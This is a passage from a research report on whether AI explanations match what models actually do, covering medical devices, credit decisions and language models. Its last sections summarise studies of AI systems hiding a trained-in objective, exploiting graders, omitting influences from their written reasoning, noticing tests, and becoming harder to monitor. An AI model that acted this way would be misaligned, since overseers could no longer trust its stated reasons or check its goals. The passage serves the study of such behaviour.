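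If regulators accept evidence of performance in place of an explanation, hospitals need to see that evidence. Researchers have found that little of it is public.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation studies, and about 18% reported their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results of the performance studies. A hospital with many elderly patients often couldn't tell from the summary whether anyone had tested a device on patients that old.

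*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 points, such as whether they described the training data. The average was 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles on good machine-learning practice in 2021.

European products do little better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products certified for sale in the EU. The median product disclosed 29% of the information the researchers looked for, and the best disclosed 61%.

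These studies cover only public documents. Regulators and notified bodies also see confidential files, so they may have checked the information missing from the public ones. But the low scores suggest that doctors often can't judge from what the manufacturer has published whether a device suits a particular patient.

### Whether doctors notice bad advice

The US exclusion assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation will rely on their own judgement, but experiments give reasons to doubt this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the whole image,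 so they had the information they needed to reject the suggestion.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations help. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They were asked to use the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

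The clinicians assessed two cases alone, then six with predictions from an AI model. In three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as signs of low bone density.

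| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the harm from the biased predictions. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice, because the heatmaps were so obviously wrong. The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients, though they might also be busier.

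Later studies tested other kinds of explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations of chest X-rays. Written explanations made clinicians rely too much on the AI, but adding heatmaps reduced this overreliance. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. The study treats correctness as separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately without giving the reason for the AI's diagnosis. Correct descriptions could also make wrong advice more convincing.

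In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians accepted about half of the AI's false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format combined a box around the relevant area with a written report, but physicians using it still got 32% of their diagnoses wrong. The study deliberately made half of the AI's diagnoses wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

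The results are better in dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations, though 34 of them did better with explanations and 20 did worse. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that clear and relevant explanations can increase trust and confusing ones can reduce it.

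The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

| Advice from GPT-4 | How often its main diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed right advice | How often they followed wrong advice |
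|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed correct advice somewhat more often, and the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

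The results for ranked lists are a problem for the FDA's approach. In 2022 the agency argued that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options, and it still treats lists more favourably. In this experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came at the top of a list. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few difficult cases could explain much of the difference.

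### Whether validation matters more than explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explainability methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap might highlight the part of the lung where a patient has pneumonia, but the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to the infection or to something else in the same place. The doctor may assume that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. The paper instead recommends thorough validation in many different groups of patients.

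In a related argument, the philosopher Alex John London concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that insisting on explainable AI could harm patients if it meant choosing a less accurate system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they use lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medicine accepts such treatments because trials show they work, and plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong.

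One objection is that a drug works much the same way across hospitals, while a model may depend on local habits. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. If a hospital changed how it arranged religious visits, the predictions could become wrong even though the patients were no different. London could answer that this is a reason to validate the model in each hospital and keep monitoring it.

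*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case that is harder for those who favor validation to answer. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler, readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers worried that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

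Validating the model on more hospital records would probably have confirmed the pattern, because other hospitals also treat people with asthma more intensively. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had been sent home and died. Someone who could read the model could have found the problem without a trial, just by noticing one absurd rule.

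Ghassemi and colleagues think explanation methods can help developers find faults and audit a system. They object mainly to using these methods to reassure doctors about individual results. Research on COVID-19 supports this distinction. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* recounts how DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods to discover that models for detecting the disease on X-rays relied on text markers and image borders. Those researchers were looking for faults and had time to examine many images, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had similar clues but were trying to diagnose a patient.

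Others would make the duty to explain depend on the risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that found accurate but opaque systems tolerable for low-risk screening and intolerable for high-risk interventions. The paper also suggests holding AI to the standard of explanation expected of human reasoning. Doctors can usually give reasons that colleagues find sensible, but a language model can also give sensible reasons that played no part in its diagnosis.

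*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that an explanation must be accurate and that clinicians also need to know a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and supporting evidence. Supporters of validation should also want clinicians to have this information, because a doctor can't act on evidence that only the manufacturer and the regulator have seen.

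## How well accepted explanations match what the model did

Regulators usually accept a type of explanation, such as a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a list of principal reasons, but an explanation of that type can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for feature attributions, and more recently for the reasons language models give for their own answers.

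### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 US data scientists who used explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME at work. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always ran several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the tools give conflicting explanations. One data scientist recalled a refused loan for which one tool showed a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another showed it as a factor against refusal.

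The data scientists rarely compared the tools' numbers directly, because the tools use different scales. Instead, they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons, each with 1 meaning full agreement.

The example applicant's two sets of Shapley values show how the measures work. With the average applicant as the baseline, income contributes −40, debt −30 and time at the address −15. With a baseline of zero for everything, they contribute +120, −60 and +3.

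| Measure | What it compares | Result for the two attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top inputs that are on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are on both lists and push the same way | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | How similarly the lists order a chosen set of inputs | 1 |
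| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 1 |

The two attributions agree completely on which inputs mattered most, but only debt pushes the score the same way in both.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended towards opposite rankings of those facts for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on data containing 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. When the model classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on which regions of an image mattered.

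In a separate survey, 14 practitioners said they had encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite tool, and five had no method. Only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. A bank allowed to choose its own methods, as under China's financial standard, could easily do so in the same way.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Both of the applicant's attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more often. The choice of tool would then matter less, but two tools can agree and both be misleading. A model's owner can also deliberately build a model that misleads attribution tools.

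### What an attribution can't show

People often use feature attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models these predictions are no more reliable than guessing.

Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one. Linear here means that if the inputs don't interact, each input's contribution depends only on its own part of the model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

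Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn 30 and half earn 50, and compare two models that differ only in how they treat income.

| Income | Points under model A | Points under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 140 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 |
| 35 | 140 | 100 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 |

In both models the average applicant gets 160 points for income and the example applicant gets 120, so income's Shapley value is −40. But if the applicant's income rises from 30 to 35, the score goes up by 20 points under model A and down by 20 under model B. A letter saying that income lowered the score by 40 points would be true of both models, but under model B it would probably mislead the applicant.

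The proof generalises this example. No matter how a model behaves near the applicant's income, changing its behaviour at other incomes can give the applicant any attribution at all. So someone who sees only the attribution can't reliably tell whether a higher income would help or hurt.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the people used for comparison must fall outside that range. Second, the model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but the example lender's original formula isn't, because it gives extra income the same effect everywhere.

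The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether each explanation method could be used to predict if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

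Blattner and Spiess found the opposite for complex credit models, where SHAP did far better than LIME. But they improved four inputs together and measured how far the predicted risk fell, while Bilodeau and colleagues moved one input by up to a tenth of its range. A tool that does well on one of these tasks can do badly on the other, so lenders should test their tools on the kind of claim they intend to make.

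Attributions remain reliable for linear models, and gradients remain reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change an input and see how the output changes, but getting a guarantee this way takes many runs. In one of the paper's examples, detecting with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in 10 inputs takes about 20,000 runs, and that figure grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking one specific claim, such as "an income of 35 would have raised your score", takes only one run.

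### Tests of faithfulness also disagree

Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment. An applicant has both, but the lender names only the bankruptcy as the reason. One common test checks whether the model still rejects the applicant when everything except the named reason is removed. It does, so the explanation passes. Another test checks whether the decision changes when only the named reason is removed. The explanation fails this test because the model still rejects the applicant for the court judgment.

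Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that neither kind of test is the correct one in general. If a refusal is explained by "bankruptcy", that could mean that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have passed without it. Whoever chooses the test must first decide what the explanation means.

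Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for writing adverse action notices that compares the applicant with an approved applicant and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries and omits the combination that raised the score most.

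Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for card use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but in the bankruptcy example, changing either factor alone doesn't change the result, so neither would count as a reason.

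Regulation B requires accurate reasons but doesn't settle which group a rejected applicant should be compared with to find them. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an adverse action notice favours comparing the applicant with people who barely passed, which is one of the two methods in the regulation's official commentary.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Counterfactuals are much easier to verify. Anyone with the model can confirm, with one run each, that the example applicant would have passed with an income of 39.25, with a debt of about 7.7, or with 80 months at the address. All three are true, but an applicant who receives only one doesn't learn about the others.

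The lender chooses which explanation to send, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. If the debt figure in its file is wrong, the statement about debt would expose the mistake, so a lender that wanted to avoid a dispute could send the one about the address instead. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research warning that providers can select explanations that are difficult to contest. The Court of Justice's requirement to identify the data used makes the mistake harder to hide, because the applicant would see the wrong debt figure anyway.

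The lender could let applicants try out their own figures, which would give them the choice. But if the tool showed exact scores, they could work out this lender's formula in a few tries.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can give reasons in two ways. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain the answer afterwards.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic on the reasoning that models write before answering. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned to exploit hints for reward through further training mentioned the hints less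 than 2% of the time.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer along one internal path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. Similarly, a model that refuses a loan might give the reasons loan officers usually write, even if something else caused the refusal.

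Tracing a model's internal computation couldn't be used as a routine check at that time. The method captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding the result took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Young repeated the hint experiment in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it also varied with the type of hint. Larger models weren't clearly better.

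| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two hints resemble things a loan file might contain, such as an earlier refusal or a senior officer's opinion.

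These results don't show that models became more honest after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a different scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three ways of scoring the same responses gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

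Applicants would probably see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. The "reasoning path" that China's regulator tells banks to keep is therefore more useful to an auditor than the explanation sent to the customer.

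Even a model's written reasoning can misrepresent when the model decided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions they could often read the final answer from a model's internals long before its written reasoning revealed it. On difficult questions, the written reasoning more closely reflected when the model reached its answer.

Other researchers test whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested improved predictions of its behaviour, and the best corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped human participants too.

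An explanation that looks better to people may not be more faithful to what the model did. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, the edits were closer to what people would choose but less likely to change the decision.

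*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons may also affect its decision. If a lender asks for an explanation only after a complaint, the model may describe a slightly different process from the one that refused the loan.

The most direct way to check an explanation is to edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for thousands of unexpected behaviours. In one case, a model misread what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two misleading parameters, it made the mistake once in 30. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internals and asked it to predict the effects of such edits. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, so at least for this purpose, rerunning the model is still better than reading its internals.

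Lenders can also use a language model only to write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal letter that Claude wrote from another model's SHAP values. In it, Claude attributes the refusal to the length of the loan and recommends asking for a term closer to 18 months. The letter scores 100% for faithfulness, but the score only measures whether it matches the SHAP values. Someone would have to rerun the scoring model with an 18-month loan to find out whether the advice is right.

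### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A short scorecard or decision tree needs no separate explanation because people can follow its steps directly.

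Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts. Krishna and colleagues' results offer some support, though from a very small dataset. On the German credit data, their logistic regression was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for their neural network and 75% for their best model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that complex models now outperform simpler ones on credit benchmarks by enough that lenders are unwilling to give them up.

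Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like the example lender's, where a few facts matter and the applicant is owed a true reason. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite similar advice from international insurance supervisors, who suggest that insurers consider simpler models when the risks are high or explanation tools are too limited. A lender that receives letters could use a language model to extract the applicant's income and debt, then apply a readable formula to those figures. The applicant could check the extracted figures against the letter.

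Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes, so readable models don't guarantee good oversight.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to help someone contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals partly for this reason. A counterfactual can show someone that a decision relied on a wrong debt figure without explaining the model's internal workings.

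This is a good answer to the demand for a full account of a neural network, but it works better for contesting wrong facts than for contesting unfair rules. An applicant can't object to the 30-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt without knowing it exists. The explanation must also be true, because a false reason would lead the applicant to check the wrong part of the file and might lead them to think there was nothing to contest.

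### Which standards require a true explanation

| Standard | Must the explanation match the model? | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | The data protection authority or a court |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | The market surveillance authority |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Not expressly | A regulator or court |
| China's financial standard | Not expressly, though it includes a basic test of counterfactuals | The assessor, or an auditor who reruns a saved version |
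| US Regulation B | Yes | Regulators, courts and the bank's own reviewers |
| US guidance on software that advises doctors | Not expressly | The FDA |
| US defence policy | It doesn't require reasons for each decision | The department's testers and reviewers |

Even the two standards that clearly require a true explanation don't specify how to test whether it is true. None of these standards lets the person who receives the explanation run the model, so that person has to persuade an authority or a court to investigate, usually without knowing whether the explanation is false.

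To test whether an explanation matches what the model did, an investigator would need the exact version of the model that made the decision, the applicant's data and permission to change the inputs. Banks that follow China's financial standard would already have the old versions of their models. For a language model, the investigator would also need the full prompt and enough repeated runs to distinguish a real effect from random variation.

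## Whether these explanations would reveal a system pursuing the wrong goal

Suppose two lenders use the scoring formula from the first section. One, the repayment lender, fitted it to past loans to predict who would repay. The other, the fee lender, fitted it to predict who would pay the most in late fees, which is how it makes its money. Both arrived at the same weights, so both give the example applicant a score of 563 and refuse the loan.

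Exactly equal weights would be a coincidence, but similar weights are plausible. A borrower who stops paying altogether pays no fees. If most borrowers who keep up a loan are sometimes late, the fee lender's best customers are largely people who can afford to keep paying. High income and low debt would then predict both repayment and fee revenue.

### Identical formulas, identical explanations

The applicant would get the same explanation from both lenders. Each could truthfully write that income lowered the score most and that an income of 39.25 would have been enough.

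Every explanation method in the first section starts from the model *f*, the applicant's details *x* and, for Shapley values, a comparison group *D*:

$$\text{explanation}=E(f,x,D)$$

The training goal helped determine *f*, but the method doesn't use that goal. If the two lenders have the same *f*, then *E* gives the same result for both lenders, whichever applicant and comparison group are used. Neither a more faithful method nor publishing the formula would reveal a difference in their goals.

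The two lenders make the same decisions at first, but their different goals matter once conditions change. Suppose the economy improves, defaults become rare, and both lenders refit their formulas to new data. The repayment lender's weights stay almost the same. The fee lender finds that people with more debt now pay late more often, so its weight on debt changes from −3 to +1. The example applicant now scores 500 + 120 + 20 + 3 = 643, and the fee lender approves the loan.

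### When an explanation would show the difference

Once the weights differ, an explanation can expose the fee lender. Another applicant earns 20, owes nothing and has spent 12 months at the same address. Under the fee lender's new formula, this applicant scores 586 points and is refused. One true counterfactual is that the applicant would have passed with a debt of 14. A letter stating this would give the applicant reason to ask why the lender prefers customers with debts.

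The lender could avoid sending it by citing income instead, since an income of 23.5 would also have been enough and a letter about income looks normal. In the United States the lender could even list "debt" among its reasons, because Regulation B doesn't require it to state whether a factor was too high or too low. The applicant would probably find the reason puzzling and suspect a mistake in the file.

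The people most at risk from the fee lender are the ones it approves, and they are the least likely to receive an explanation. Neither Regulation B nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act would normally entitle them to reasons for an approval. The GDPR could cover an automatic approval, since a loan contract has legal effects, but few people ask why they were approved.

Disclosing the training target would distinguish the two lenders even while their weights were the same. One line in a file, such as "target: late fees paid within 24 months", would be enough. An auditor could check that line against the script and data used to train the model.

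The argument also applies to models whose outputs differ only on inputs nobody has tested. If two models give the same outputs for every input an investigator tries, any explanation that relies only on those outputs will be the same for both.

### A health score that predicted cost instead of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a real system with the wrong target. US health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The programmes were meant for the sickest patients, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

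Cost and need differ because access to care is unequal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and therefore cost more. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

The hospital automatically flagged anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged, a share that rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. Retraining a model on a different target made a smaller but still large difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group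 when the researchers' own model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

A Black patient with five chronic illnesses and few medical appointments might have scored just below the cut-off. That score could have had several true explanations.

| Kind of explanation | What it could have told the patient or hospital |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Low spending and few hospital visits lowered the score most |
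| Counterfactual about care | Two more hospital stays last year would have raised the score above the cut-off |
| Counterfactual about race | A different race would have changed nothing, because race wasn't an input |
| Validation report | The model predicts costs equally well for Black and white patients |
| Training target | The model predicts future health costs |

The first two accounts contain a hint of the wrong goal, but a doctor might see nothing wrong because past hospital visits are also a sensible predictor of need. The counterfactual about race and the validation report are both falsely reassuring. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* attributes the report's finding to Obermeyer and colleagues. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation,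 because cost was a reliable measure of how much care people used.

Only the training target reveals the problem, and a reader still has to know that cost is a poor measure of need for some groups. Predicting cost was a common and fairly open practice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect undertreatment. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

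Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem without explaining any individual score. They had the scores and medical records of almost 50,000 patients, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. This form of outcomes analysis uses a different outcome from the one the model was trained to predict. They then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. Their detailed findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, although the manufacturer reproduced the main result on its own national data.

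No patient was likely to start such an investigation. The hospital didn't send refusal letters to people it hadn't considered for the programme.

### A language model with a hidden objective

The lender and the hospital's supplier both knew what they had trained their models to predict. But a language model can learn an objective that nobody chose, and its developer could then fill in the technical documentation honestly and still describe the wrong objective.

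In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue the wrong goal. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing.

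A user who asked this model why a recipe contained chocolate might be told that chocolate adds richness. That could be true, but it wouldn't be why the model added it.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

| Access | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and training data | 3 | All three found the objective |
| Conversations with the model only | 1 | Did not find it |

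The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the flaw, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to recognise. One team's failure with conversation alone doesn't prove that conversation is never enough. The exercise was easier than many real audits because the teams had good reason to expect a flaw.

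A refused applicant has even less access than the team that failed, since most applicants get one letter and can't question the model. Under the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority can demand training data, so its access is much closer to that of the successful teams.

### Models that aim to please the grader

Marks and colleagues planted their model's objective deliberately, but ordinary training can produce something similar. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually another program) scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Instead of learning to do the task as intended, a model can learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking.

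The difficulty is the same as with the two lenders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, someone has to create a situation where they would act differently.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

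| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| From late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on what the grader supposedly wanted. These versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. In another experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was also much more sensitive to the grader than the original. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

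Suppose the late version keeps its promise because it expects the grader to reward honesty. If asked why, it could answer that it had promised. A model that cared about the promise itself would give the same answer, so a supervisor would have no grounds to prefer either model.

The written reasoning is sometimes more informative. Højmark and colleagues note that it often made the late version's choice explicit. But in their targeted tests, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted on its preferences in 39–42%. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would therefore have missed some cases.

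### Models that suspect a test

Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been much simpler, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model might detect the test and choose whatever it predicted the evaluator wanted. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

This is a problem for any standard that relies on testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on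 the findings, gives some of the details:

- In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

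A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internals to look for cases where this awareness did affect its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

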